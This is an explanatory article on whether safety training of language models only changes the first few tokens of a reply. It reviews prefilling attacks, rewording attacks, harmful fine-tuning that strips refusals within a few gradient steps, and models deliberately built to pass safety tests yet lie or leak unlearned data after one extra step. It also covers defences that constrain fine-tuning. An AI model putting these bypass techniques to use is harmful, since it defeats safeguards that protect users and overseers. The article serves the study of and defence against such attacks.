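# Does training language models on a few decisive tokens produce only shallow changes in behavior?

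## How training signal is spread over tokens, and how to tell whether a change is shallow

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Its developers first train it on a huge amount of writing, which produces a base model, and then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and decline some requests. This second stage, called post-training, changes the model's behavior a great deal, but some researchers have long suspected that much of the change is shallow. In *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) compared the base model Llama-2-7B with its chat version on 1,000 examples. At 77.7% of positions in the chat model's answers, the base model's top choice for the next word or word fragment matched the chat model's. The differences were mostly in openings, connecting phrases and safety disclaimers, and they shrank as the answer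 went on.

A few words can largely determine the rest of a reply, though. If a reply to a dangerous request begins with "Sorry", a refusal will nearly always follow. Some training methods deliberately put most of the training signal on such decisive words, and others do so unintentionally. Does the resulting change last when someone starts the reply differently, rewords the request or trains the model a little more? This question comes up in refusal training, in tuning to human preferences, in reinforcement learning for reasoning and in attempts to make a model forget something.

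### From tokens to losses

Models read and write tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. Given a prompt x, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of a whole response y with n tokens is therefore a product:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Write ℓₜ for the log-probability of the t-th token given the prompt and all the tokens before it. Then:

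log P(y | x) = ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ

A method that makes a response less likely can lower every term in this sum a little or one term a lot, and reach the same total.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest kind of post-training. People or other models write good responses, and training raises the probability of those responses by minimizing

SFT loss = −(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ)

averaged over the examples. Every token counts once. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, describes SFT as a per-token update, in contrast to methods that judge a response as a whole.

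The method that gives the book its title, RLHF for short, belongs to the second group. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then trains on its own responses to score well. In the form that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give as standard, training maximizes

average reward r(x, y) − β × KL(P ‖ P_ref)

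Here r(x, y) is the reward model's score, and P_ref is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. For next-token distributions, it is the sum of P(v) × log(P(v) / P_ref(v)) over all tokens v in the vocabulary, and it is zero when the two distributions are identical. β sets how strongly the objective penalizes divergence from the reference model.

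Researchers can compute this divergence separately at each position in a response, and the resulting per-token KL divergence is the usual way to show where training has changed a model. In practice, the penalty is also applied per token. *Safe RLHF* (2023), for instance, penalizes each token by β times the log-ratio of its probabilities under the two models. But the objective depends only on the total, so it doesn't specify where in the response the divergence should occur.

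Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, drops the separate reward model and learns straight from the pairs. Let y⁺ be the preferred response and y⁻ the other one, and let R(y) = log P(y | x) − log P_ref(y | x), the amount by which training has raised or lowered a response's log-probability. Then:

DPO loss = −log σ(β × [R(y⁺) − R(y⁻)])

The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as R(y) for the preferred response rises relative to R(y) for the other response. Because R(y) is a difference of two log-probabilities, it is also a sum over tokens, and each token again counts once.

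All three methods fit one template. For each response, the parameters move in the direction

w₁∇ℓ₁ + w₂∇ℓ₂ + … + wₙ∇ℓₙ

where ∇ℓₜ is the change in parameters that would most quickly raise the t-th token's log-probability, and wₜ is that token's weight. In SFT every weight is 1. In DPO all tokens of the preferred response share one positive weight and all tokens of the other response share its negative, with a size that grows when the model ranks the pair wrongly. In reinforcement learning the weight is the advantage, an estimate of how much better than expected things turned out. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) uses this template to compare training methods, and splits each of them into a data source, a reward function and a rule for the weights. The split between data and weights will matter again below.

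### Three meanings of "concentration"

In papers, the claim that training concentrates on a few tokens can mean three different things, which are easy to confuse.

Sometimes the designer of a training method chooses how to weight the tokens. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) multiply each token's term in the DPO loss by its own weight. To get the weights, they ask the model which of two responses is better and record how strongly it attends to each token while answering. In one of their set-ups, preferred responses average 269 tokens, and the heaviest token carries on average about 12% of the total weight, roughly 33 times an equal share.

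Gradients can be uneven across tokens even when the loss weights every token equally. If the model gives the correct next token a probability p, the SFT loss pushes up that token's score, the raw number from which the model computes its probability, with a gradient of size 1 − p. The gradient is therefore 0.95 for a token with probability 0.05, but only 0.01 for a token with probability 0.99. Updates can also be uneven in reinforcement learning. *S2T-RLHF* (2026) argues that a single reward at the end gives most tokens weights of the same sign, but that a small subset of tokens with outsized influence on the reward model can still dominate the update.

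In the third meaning, researchers compare the finished model with its predecessor, without examining the training, and find that the two differ at few positions. *Sparse but Critical* (2026), by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two descendants trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. On competition mathematics, one descendant's next-token distribution was almost identical to the base model's at more than 83% of positions, and the other's at more than 98%.

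None of these implies the others. A designer can give a token ten times the normal weight, but if the model already predicts it with probability 0.999, the push is 10 × 0.001 = 0.01, far less than the 0.5 that an ordinary token predicted with probability 0.5 receives. Heavy weights or steep gradients on a few tokens also don't confine the change to those tokens, because every position in a response uses the same parameters. SFT gradients are always uneven, since the model is always surer of some tokens than of others, yet when the Qwen team fine-tuned the same base model with SFT, the differences spread across the whole response. Differences can also be sparse when no designer picks out the important tokens, as in the two sparse models, whose training scored each response as a whole. And a finished model that matches its predecessor at most positions may have received plenty of gradient there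 that cancelled out over many steps.

A change concentrated on a few tokens can peak later than the start of the response. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model trained to assess a conversation before committing to a decision. The model's divergence from its untrained version spreads over the assessment, peaks near the decision token and then fades.

What agreement with the base model means also depends on the text used to measure it. Lin and colleagues and the Qwen team measured divergence along responses that the trained model itself had produced. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) measured it along harmful answers, which a safety-trained model would hardly ever write. Agreement partway through a refusal is no cause for concern, since base models also tend to continue refusals with more refusal, but agreement partway through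 a harmful answer means that safety training has not changed the model's predictions at that point.

*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this idea. It defines alignment as shallow when the trained model fits the training data closely over the first few tokens and stays arbitrarily close to the base model beyond some later position. This definition covers how far into the response a change extends, but not whether it survives changes to the request or the weights. "Shallow change" here therefore means, more broadly, a change in behavior that holds in ordinary use but fails when the opening of the response, the wording of the request or the weights shift slightly.

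### A refusal one token deep

A hypothetical example shows how a shallow change can look like a deep one. Suppose a harmful request has only one harmful answer, which is twenty tokens long. Before training, the model picks the compliant first token with probability 0.5, then completes the answer with probability 0.8. The full answer therefore has probability 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

Training now cuts the first token's probability to 0.001 and leaves the probabilities of later tokens unchanged. The probability of the full answer falls to 0.001 × 0.8 = 0.0008, a 500-fold drop. Anyone who sends the request and reads the replies will see the model refuse. But if they supply the first token themselves, the probability of the rest is still 0.8, as it was before training. Qi and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which the first token's probability drops to zero but the rest of the answer remains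 certain once that token is given.

A second model could reach the same 0.0008 by cutting each of the twenty token probabilities by about 27%. Its first token is still fairly likely, at 0.37, but once that token is supplied, the rest of the answer has a probability of about 0.002, compared with 0.8 for the shallow model. The DPO loss is the same for both models if they assign the same probability to the preferred response, because the loss depends only on the total probability of each response. The KL penalty differs between them, but it wrongly favors the shallow model. If every position has just one alternative to the harmful token, and both models match the reference after taking an alternative, the total divergence is about 0.69 for the shallow model and 0.89 for the other.

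### Three tests

Both models would score the same under ordinary sampling, so telling which one training has produced requires a test that disturbs the normal conditions. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the model produces the output it was trained to avoid.

The prefilling test supplies the first tokens of the response and lets the model continue. It measures the 0.8 in the example almost directly and is the natural test for depth along the response. On the safety-trained models that Qi and colleagues examined, the attack success rate rose from near zero to over 50% as the supplied opening grew longer. Failing the test shows that the behavior depended on the opening, but passing shows only that the model recovers from the openings tested, at the positions tested. Lyu and colleagues found that a short harmful passage in the middle of a refusal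 could redirect what followed, even after many tokens of refusing. The test also needs a baseline, since an attack success rate of 30% is a small improvement if the untrained model scores 35% and a large one if it scores 90%.

The rewording test makes the same request in another phrasing, format or language. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment-Weighted DPO*, report that safety-trained models remain vulnerable to requests that disguise harmful intent through indirect phrasing. They attribute this to models rejecting harmful prompts without understanding why they are harmful. They may well be right, but failing this test is poor evidence of how far into a response the trained change extends. A model could have learned a refusal that holds for a hundred tokens but never start it, because the new phrasing did not resemble anything in the training prompts. Passing can also mislead,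 if the model has become more likely to refuse everything. The test should therefore include a measure of over-refusal, the refusing of harmless requests.

In the retraining test, researchers train the model a little further, on harmful or ordinary data, and check whether the old behavior returns. Only this test changes the weights, and it can expose problems the other two miss. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) built models, including one based on Llama-3.2-3B, that passed standard tests of safety, unlearning and honesty. After one gradient step on harmless instruction data, the same models answered harmful queries, leaked the supposedly unlearned data and lied. The researchers trained the models to fail in this way, so the result doesn't show how often such failures arise by accident, but it does prove that no amount of questioning a model from the outside can rule them out.

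A bad result on the retraining test does not by itself show that the earlier training was shallow, because enough training on harmful examples will teach nearly any model to comply. Reports of the test should therefore state the amount of retraining and, ideally, include a comparison with a model that never had the old behavior. If the comparison model learns the behavior just as fast, the test has measured new learning rather than the return of a hidden behavior.

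### Concentration or coverage

Suppose a method puts most of its signal on a few tokens and the result fails these tests. There are two quite different explanations.

On one account, the changes are shallow because the training update is concentrated on the early tokens. Later tokens receive almost none of it, so the model's behavior after a bad opening never changes. Young (2026), in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, argues for a strong form of this view, in which positions after the point where a response's harmfulness is determined get no gradient under standard objectives, so better optimization cannot help.

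The other account attributes shallowness to the situations that training covered. Qi and colleagues point out that people writing SFT examples do not begin a harmful answer and then refuse halfway through, and that a model which has learned to open with a refusal will almost never produce a harmful opening for reinforcement learning to penalize. In the example above, only about ten of 10,000 sampled responses would start with the compliant token, which is too few for the weighting of later tokens to matter much. In SFT on refusals, no example contains the compliant opening, so reweighting tokens cannot train the model on what should follow it.

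The two accounts predict different results. If concentrated signal makes the change shallow, spreading the signal more evenly over the same data should make the change more robust, and putting heavy weights on a few tokens should make it fragile even when the data covers bad openings. If poor coverage is the cause, an ordinary unweighted loss should be enough once the data includes responses that start badly and recover, and reweighting the old data should help little. These predictions are hard to test separately because remedies tend to change both the spread of the signal and the coverage of the data. Young's proposal, for example, adds a penalty for failing to recover at each position, which spreads the signal along the response. But it computes that penalty on harmful openings from outside the model's usual output, so the model also learns from new situations.

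## How much a model's refusals depend on their first words

Much of the case that refusals are shallow rests on one set of measurements, which Qi and colleagues released in 2024 and published in 2025 at ICLR, a machine learning conference. They examined how refusals begin, where safety training had changed the models, what happens when someone else writes the opening of the response, and how fast further training removes the refusals. They tested Meta's Llama-2-7B, from 2023, and Google's Gemma-7B, from 2024. Both models are several generations old, so their percentages are not a guide to current models.

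### Stock openings

HEx-PHI, the benchmark for most of these tests, contains 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories. GPT-4 graded every reply from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as harmful. The safety-trained Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its replies with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the tuned Gemma model began 96.7% with "I am unable".

Such uniform openings could be a quirk of style, so Qi and colleagues tested them on the base models, which had no safety training. They wrote the first words of each reply and let the model finish it. With no supplied words, the Llama-2 base model gave harmful replies to 68.6% of the instructions. The rate fell to 16.4% after "I cannot", 5.4% after "I cannot fulfill", and 2.1% after "I apologize, but I cannot". That last opening lowered the rate for Gemma's base model from 85.4% to 1.0%. The safety-trained Llama-2 scored 0% with no supplied words,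 so five words were enough to remove almost all of the difference between it and its base model.

Base models tend to continue a refusal with more refusal. Safety training can therefore take a shortcut by making a refusing opening more likely and relying on the model's existing language abilities for the rest.

The measure is lenient, since a base model that goes off topic after an apology also counts as harmless. The experiment shows that the shortcut exists, but not that safety training relies on it.

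### Where safety training changed the model

Qi and colleagues computed the per-token KL divergence between each base model and its safety-trained version on harmful answers to the 330 instructions. A GPT-3.5-Turbo without its safeguards had written these answers. In both the Llama and the Gemma pair, the divergence was far higher over the first few tokens than later on, so on this kind of text, safety training had mostly changed the models' predictions at the start of the answer.

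As Qi and colleagues point out in the ICLR version, a large KL divergence could mean that the trained model is safer at that position or less safe. The curve's shape also depends on what the model has learned to do first. The model in *ShallowDefend* assesses a request before answering, so it diverges at every position from its base model, which starts answering at once.

Prefilling tests this more directly. When the first five tokens of a harmful answer were already in place, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful output for 42.1% of the instructions. That share rose to 51.5% with ten tokens, 56.1% with twenty and 57.0% with forty. Most of the effect appeared within the first five tokens, and going from ten to forty added only 5.5 points. This is roughly what one would expect if the protection were concentrated in the first few tokens of the reply.

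But the curve flattens at 57%. Even when given the first forty tokens of a harmful answer, the model failed to produce a top-grade harmful reply for more than two in five instructions. The base model's rate of such replies was 68.6% without a harmful opening, and would probably have been higher with one. So although most of the change was in the first few tokens, some effect of safety training seems to have reached past them.

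Shallow refusals would also explain why repeated sampling can get harmful replies from a model. When Qi and colleagues sampled many replies to each instruction under varied settings and kept the worst one, 54.9% of the instructions yielded a harmful reply. A model that nearly always opens with a refusal will still occasionally start differently, and then little stops it from complying. The ICLR version adds that shallowness is not meant to explain every weakness in safety training, which seems right, since a model that never recognizes a reworded request as harmful is failing in a different way.

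Recent open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, still fail prefilling tests, as Struppek, Gleave and Pelrine (2026) report in *Exposing the Systematic Vulnerability of Open-Weight Models to Prefill Attacks*.

### Six steps of retraining

In the retraining test, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful instructions with harmful answers. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% before training to 22.4% after two gradient steps, 76.4% after four, and 87.9% after six. Each batch had 64 examples, so the model had seen each example no more than about four times after six steps.

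During fine-tuning on harmful answers, the loss and gradients were largest on the first few tokens. This follows from the 1 − p rule for SFT gradients, since a model that nearly always refuses assigns a tiny probability to a compliant first word. Fine-tuning also changed the model's predictions most at the first few positions.

The speed at which the model lost its refusals is weak evidence by itself that they were shallow, since a model with deeper refusals might also have lost them quickly. The position of the gradients is stronger evidence, although the large changes at the start of the response and the loss of refusals could still be two separate effects of the same training.

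Harmless training data produced a milder version of the same pattern. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model on two ordinary tasks, summarizing dialogues and turning questions into database queries. Ten gradient steps raised the attack success rate from 1.5% to 22.1% with the summarizing task and 13.6% with the query task. More than 600 steps brought it only a little higher, to 25.5% and 14.9%.

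They suggest that a chat model is likely to open a helpful reply with a phrase like "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while the training examples for these tasks start directly with the answer. The mismatch produces large gradients on the first tokens, and these updates may disturb the refusing openings as a side effect. They offer this as a hypothesis, but one of their control experiments supports it. When they raised the learning rate gradually over the first ten steps, a common practice called warm-up, the attack success rate after ordinary fine-tuning was 3.8% on the dialogue task, compared with 23.4% without warm-up, and 3.3% on the database task, compared with 15.4%. This accidental damage therefore seems to result from oversized early updates and is easy to avoid. Warm-up did not lower the rate after training on the harmful examples, which was 89.4% with it and 88.9% without.

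### Holding the first five tokens in place

If lost refusals really come from changes to the first few tokens, then preventing those changes should preserve the refusals, even while the model trains on harmful answers. Qi and colleagues tested this with a modified SFT loss. Let dₜ be the amount by which fine-tuning has raised the log-probability of the t-th token above its value in the original aligned model. The loss for one response is then

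−[(2/β₁) log σ(β₁d₁) + (2/β₂) log σ(β₂d₂) + … + (2/βₙ) log σ(βₙdₙ)]

where σ is the same function as in the DPO loss, and βₜ sets how tightly the loss holds position t. The effect is easiest to see in each token's weight:

wₜ = 2σ(−βₜdₜ)

At the start of fine-tuning, every dₜ is zero and every weight is 1, as in plain SFT. As a token becomes more likely than it was in the aligned model, its weight shrinks towards zero, so training does less to raise its probability further. A larger βₜ makes the weight shrink faster. When a token has become ten times as likely as it was in the aligned model, its weight is 0.89 with βₜ = 0.1, 0.48 with βₜ = 0.5, and 0.02 with βₜ = 2.

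Qi and colleagues set β, the strength of the constraint, to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second to fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. This let the probabilities of the first five tokens change only a little, while the rest of the answer trained almost normally. They also used warm-up, because the token weights all start at 1 and a few large early steps could undo the refusals before the constraint takes effect.

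After constrained fine-tuning with warm-up on the 100 harmful examples, the attack success rate was 4.6% for Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 88.9% after ordinary fine-tuning. For Gemma, it was 1.9% instead of 81.6%. In two other kinds of harmful fine-tuning on Llama-2, the rate fell from 79.5% to 8.1% and from 90.9% to 10.9%. Without warm-up, the constrained run on the 100 harmful examples ended at 29.1%, so the constraint and warm-up worked best together.

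The constraint usually reduced performance on ordinary tasks only slightly. Fine-tuning raised Llama-2's score for word overlap with human dialogue summaries from 25.5 to 51.7 without the constraint and to 50.1 with it. On the database task, the scores were 99.1 without it and 98.5 with it. The difference was larger in grade-school mathematics, where ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy from 25.5% to 41.7% and constrained fine-tuning raised it to 37.4%, about a quarter less improvement. The constraint did not reduce Gemma's accuracy on the same task.

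With a weak constraint on every token (β = 0.1), training on the harmful examples raised the attack success rate to 86.2%, nearly as high as with no constraint. Tightening the constraint on only the first five tokens lowered the rate to 4.6%. Unlike the gradient measurements, this result shows that the early changes were necessary for most of the damage in this set-up. Tightening the constraint on every token (β = 2) lowered the rate further, to 0.5%, but hurt performance on ordinary tasks. The model scored 92.6 on the database task and 42.5 on dialogue summaries, and its accuracy in mathematics fell to 2.1%.

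These rates are for ordinary replies, though. From the sixth token on, the constrained model still trains on a hundred harmful answers at close to full weight, so it learns how to continue such answers, and the constraint only keeps it from starting them. Nothing in the loss would make it do better on a prefilling test than the original model did, and it might well do worse.

### The constraint on newer models

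Three groups have since rerun this constrained fine-tuning to compare it with their own methods. *Defending Against Harmful Supervision Hidden in Benign Samples* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned on purely harmful data, as in the original experiment. *Safety Anchor* (Lu, Sha and colleagues, 2026) and *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) mixed 10% harmful examples into data for ordinary tasks. The table gives the attack success rate after fine-tuning. The two rates within a row are comparable, but comparisons between rows are only rough because the groups used different test questions and automatic judges.

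| Source | Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | With the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 88.9% | 4.6% |
| An and colleagues | Llama-2-7B-Chat | 87.8% | 25.2% |
| An and colleagues | Gemma-3-4B | 91.5% | 10.1% |
| An and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 95.1% | 21.5% |
| Lu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 70.7% | 25.1% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma-2-9B | 86.0% | 42.5% |
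| Wang and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0% | 78.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 94.5% | 80.0% |

The constraint helped in every row, but nowhere as much as in the original experiment. Some of the shortfall may arise because researchers have less reason to tune a rival method carefully. Such details may matter a lot. The second row uses the same model and the same kind of data as the first, and its 25.2% is close to the 29.1% that Qi and colleagues got without warm-up, though the similarity may be a coincidence.

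Tuning is less likely to explain the last row, where the models trained on grade-school mathematics as well as harmful examples. Constrained fine-tuning left Qwen2.5-7B with 56.0% accuracy, slightly below the 56.6% it started with, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 81.7%. So the constraint was tight enough to block the useful learning but still did not preserve the refusals.

A constraint based on position can also miss harmful text that comes later in a response. An and colleagues tested it on training data with this pattern. In one set of runs, the constraint lowered the attack success rate only slightly, from 77.2% to 74.7% on Llama-2 and from 90.0% to 82.7% on Gemma 3. In another set, it roughly halved the rate on Llama-2, from 42.2% to 20.3%.

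Their own method instead locates the tokens by scoring each training token with two fixed models, the aligned one and a copy whose safety training has been deliberately undone. It cuts the gradient wherever the copy gives the token a much higher probability. After training on purely harmful data with this method, the attack success rate was between 1.8% and 3.9% on the three models. The method has no rule for concentrating on the start of an answer, yet its cuts fell mainly on the early tokens of harmful answers. This is good independent support for the original finding about where the two kinds of model differ.

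### Guarding words instead of positions

Two other methods from 2026 drop the idea of fixed positions and protect particular words wherever they occur. Wang and colleagues call theirs PACT. They start by asking which tokens a safety-trained model favors more than its base model does. The safety-trained model answers a set of harmful requests, and both models then predict each next token along those answers. Every token v in the vocabulary gets a score:

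d(v) = average over requests and positions of [P_aligned(v) − P_base(v)]

The fifty tokens with the highest scores become the "safety tokens". For Qwen2.5-7B, the top ten include "I", "cannot", "can" and "provide", but also "or" and the comma. The list shows what refusals are made of, and some of its tokens have nothing to do with safety.

Wang and colleagues tested whether these tokens matter by changing their scores while Qwen2.5-7B answered harmful requests. Adding 5 to the raw score of each safety token at every step, which multiplies its odds against any unlisted token by about 148, cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%. The rate was 35.0% when they did the same to fifty random tokens instead, and 41.5% when they banned the safety tokens.

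They conclude that safe behavior depends strongly on this small set, but the two halves of the experiment don't support that equally well. Boosting the tokens was clearly enough to produce refusals, though a model pushed towards "I cannot" at every step would presumably refuse harmless requests too. Banning all fifty reduced harmless replies by only eight points, so most of those replies didn't depend on them. Qwen2.5-7B is also the base model of the pair, so it had few trained refusals to lose.

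In training, PACT adds a second term to the SFT loss:

loss = SFT loss + 3 × KL(q_ref ‖ q)

Here q is the fine-tuned model's next-token distribution over the fifty safety tokens, and q_ref is the reference model's distribution over the same tokens, with extra weight on those with a high d(v). The probabilities of all other tokens can change freely.

Because its alignment is shallow, the aligned reference model no longer gives much probability to refusing once it is partway through a harmful answer. This makes it a poor model to copy during training on such answers. PACT therefore mixes in a second set of predictions, which the same reference model makes without the user's request. The weight on this second set depends on how uncertain the fine-tuned model is among the safety tokens, compared with the reference model without the request. The formula keeps this weight between 27% and 73% in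 the early positions, and the weight decreases later in the response.

When 500 of the 5,000 training examples were harmful, ordinary fine-tuning raised Qwen2.5-7B's attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 7% to about 95%, whether the model was trained on mathematics or on classifying news. PACT kept the rate to 29.5% for mathematics and 13.5% for news, with task accuracy within one percentage point of ordinary fine-tuning. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate was 9.5% before fine-tuning and 0% after fine-tuning with PACT.

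*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* reports an experiment that adds the parts of PACT one by one. Changing what the model had to match lowered the HarmBench rate more than changing which tokens it had to match, although the title emphasizes the tokens. Holding the entire vocabulary to the reference model left the rate at 73.0%. Restricting this to the fifty safety tokens lowered it only to 69.0%, and weighting them by importance lowered it to 51.5%. The rate fell to 10.5% when Wang and colleagues mixed in the predictions made without the request. It isn't obvious why this works so well, since those predictions are still based on the earlier words of the harmful answer.

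Bach and Tran (2026), in *Guardrails in Logit Space*, propose something much simpler, called safety token regularization. They pick words by hand from typical refusals, namely "I", "cannot" and "can't". Then they penalize any change in the logits of the chosen words, which are the raw scores that the model turns into probabilities:

penalty = λ × average over positions of Σₖ (zₖ − zₖ_ref)²

The sum runs over the chosen tokens, zₖ is a token's logit in the fine-tuned model, and zₖ_ref is its logit in the model before fine-tuning. Applying the penalty to a single word is often enough to preserve refusals. After fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful replies to 62.3% of test requests without the penalty and to none with a penalty on "I" alone. For Llama-3-8B, the rate was 47.3% without the penalty, 13.5% with it on "I", 7.7% with it on "cannot" and 4.0% with it on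 both, compared with 12.7% before fine-tuning.

Fine-tuning on harmless data gave similar results. Training Llama-2 on Alpaca, a large set of everyday instructions, raised its harmful response rate from zero to 23.7% in one configuration, and a penalty on "I" limited the rate to 2.9%. The loss on held-out Alpaca examples rose only from 0.79 to 0.80 in a comparable run.

Bach and Tran caution, however, that constraints on tokens alone may not be enough for comprehensive safety alignment, and they present the method as a light addition to other measures. They report that penalizing changes in the logits of randomly chosen tokens made the fine-tuned models safer too. This result complicates their own account, and they do not know why it occurs.

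### Why guarding so little preserves so much

One answer is that the first words of a reply determine whether the model refuses. Lu and colleagues give the most extreme demonstration. Their method takes a few harmful requests and records the model's last internal state after reading each one, just before it computes the probabilities for the first token of its reply. During fine-tuning, a penalty discourages these states from changing, so it applies at only one position per request. Using a single request reduced the share of harmful replies after fine-tuning from 67.8% to about 6%.

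Applying the same penalty to earlier layers did not work, because the remaining layers could learn to undo the restriction. With the penalty at layer 30 of 32, 55.9% of replies were still harmful, compared with 5.8% when it was at the last layer. So fine-tuning can change much of what happens inside the model without affecting its refusals, as long as the first word stays the same. Protection against one harmful request extends to others because the model represents them in similar ways. In the final layer, unseen harmful requests were an average distance of 2.5 from the anchor, compared with 6.8 for harmless ones.

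These results don't suggest that the guarded models had lost the ability to produce harmful answers, or that they would detect a problem partway through one. Lu and colleagues state that their method does not directly address attacks that leave the weights unchanged. Prefilling is one such attack. A guard that copies the aligned model at the first word cannot add depth that the aligned model lacked.

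The gate can't fully explain the results, however, because random tokens also work, and they have no special place in a refusal. This suggests that any tie to the old model slows the drift away from it. The form of the penalty in safety token regularization fits this reading. A word's probability depends on its logit relative to all the others, so a compliant word can still become more likely than "I" even if the logit for "I" is fixed. If the refusals survive anyway, the penalty is probably restraining the model more broadly. Bach and Tran found a further sign of this in commonsense reasoning, which doesn't involve refusing. In one configuration, ordinary fine-tuning went badly and reached an average accuracy of 54.8%, while the penalized version reached 70.8%.

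The random tokens in the PACT experiment had no effect, but this does not contradict Bach and Tran's result, because they used random tokens to keep a model from changing during training. Wang and colleagues pushed a finished model towards random tokens, which will not produce a refusal. Distinguishing the gate from the general restraint would require a version of PACT that holds fifty random tokens in place during fine-tuning.

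Some guarded models ended up safer than they were before fine-tuning. One Llama-3.1-8B model, for example, went from 9.5% to 0% with PACT, so the method does more than preserve existing behavior. The extra pressure towards refusal words may make the model more cautious in general, in which case it may also refuse more harmless requests. Accuracy in mathematics or news classification would not reveal this, since those tasks contain nothing that a cautious model might refuse.

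These results also bear on whether shallow changes come from a concentrated signal or from poor coverage. In one comparison on Llama-3.1-8B, Wang and colleagues added 500 safe examples to the fine-tuning data instead of using PACT. The HarmBench rate was still 84.5%, against 1.0% with PACT. A narrow signal on the right predictions preserved refusals far better than extra data of the usual kind, so concentration is not a weakness in itself, at least when the disturbance is fine-tuning.

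But the constraint protects a model's refusals only during fine-tuning that includes it. Qi and colleagues propose it for companies that let customers fine-tune a model on the company's servers, where the company controls the loss. Anyone who has the weights can leave the constraint out of the loss, and these experiments give no reason to think that a model trained with the constraint would then lose its refusals more slowly than Llama-2 did.

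## Why ordinary training changes the early tokens most

The usual losses in safety training treat every token position the same way, yet the trained models differ from their base models mostly at the start of a harmful answer. Two papers from 2026 try to derive this pattern from the mathematics of training. Young starts from where in a response its harmfulness is decided, and Lyu and colleagues start from how confident the model already is about each next token.

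### Harm as a running forecast

Young fixes one prompt and gives every possible response y a harm score H(y). In the simplest case the score is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for a harmless one. Partway through a response the final score is still uncertain, but it has an expected value:

hₜ = average of H(y) over the model's continuations of y₁ … yₜ

h₀ is the model's average harm before it writes anything, and hₙ is the score of the finished response. The average of the next forecast over the possible next tokens equals the present forecast, because the present forecast already accounts for those tokens. Mathematicians call a sequence with this property a martingale.

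Each token moves the forecast up or down. The harm information of position t is the average square of that movement:

Iₜ = average of (hₜ − hₜ₋₁)²

A martingale's movements at different positions are uncorrelated, so their average squares, I₁, I₂, …, Iₙ, add up to the variance of the final score. The harm information at each position is therefore that position's share of the uncertainty about the outcome.

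Take a model that refuses a harmful request with its first token with probability 0.9 and complies with probability 0.1. After a refusing first token, the response ends up harmful with probability 0.02. After a compliant one, the probability is 0.95. The forecast before the first token is

h₀ = 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.113

The first token moves it to either 0.02 or 0.95, so

I₁ = 0.9 × (0.02 − 0.113)² + 0.1 × (0.95 − 0.113)² ≈ 0.078

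A yes-or-no outcome with probability 0.113 has a variance of 0.113 × 0.887, or about 0.100. The first token accounts for 78% of that variance, and all later tokens together account for the other 22%, or about 0.022.

### From harm information to gradients

Reinforcement learning lowers average harm by following its gradient. With ∇ℓₜ again as the gradient of the t-th token's log-probability, it is

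average of H(y) × (∇ℓ₁ + ∇ℓ₂ + … + ∇ℓₙ)

over responses sampled from the model. Young takes the part that belongs to one position, the average of H(y) × ∇ℓₜ, and simplifies it in two steps. Given the first t tokens, ∇ℓₜ is fixed and only the harm score still varies, so hₜ can replace H(y). And ∇ℓₜ, which statisticians call the score function, averages to zero over the possible t-th tokens, because their probabilities must add up to 1 and raising some means lowering others. When one of two quantities averages to zero, the average of their product is their covariance. Hence

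Gₜ = average over openings y₁ … yₜ₋₁ of Cov(hₜ, ∇ℓₜ)

A position contributes to the gradient only if the choice of token there changes the expected harm.

Suppose the first k tokens determine the harm score, whatever comes after them. Young calls k the harm horizon. Beyond it, hₜ is the same for every possible next token, and a constant has zero covariance with anything, so Gₜ = 0 for every t > k. This is the zero-gradient theorem. At positions up to k, the size of Gₜ is at most a multiple of √Iₜ, so positions with little harm information get little gradient signal.

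Reinforcement learning with one reward per response still adjusts the probability of every token it samples, including those past the horizon. The adjustments past the horizon average to zero over many samples, leaving only noise.

Young then adds the KL penalty and works out where training would converge. If the pressure against harm is weak, the divergence from the base model at position t is at most proportional to Iₜ. According to Young, this explains the falling KL curve that Qi and colleagues measured, but the theorem averages over openings that the model itself writes, whereas the measured curve comes from supplied harmful answers.

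### A branch that training rarely visits

Suppose training raises the probability of a refusing first token from 0.9 to 0.999 and changes nothing else.

| | Refusal at 0.9 | Refusal at 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| Average harm | 0.113 | 0.021 |
| Total variance of harm | 0.100 | 0.020 |
| Part from the first token | 0.078 | 0.0009 |
| Part from later tokens after a refusal | 0.018 | 0.020 |
| Part from later tokens after compliance | 0.005 | 0.00005 |
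| Probability of harm once the model complies | 0.95 | 0.95 |

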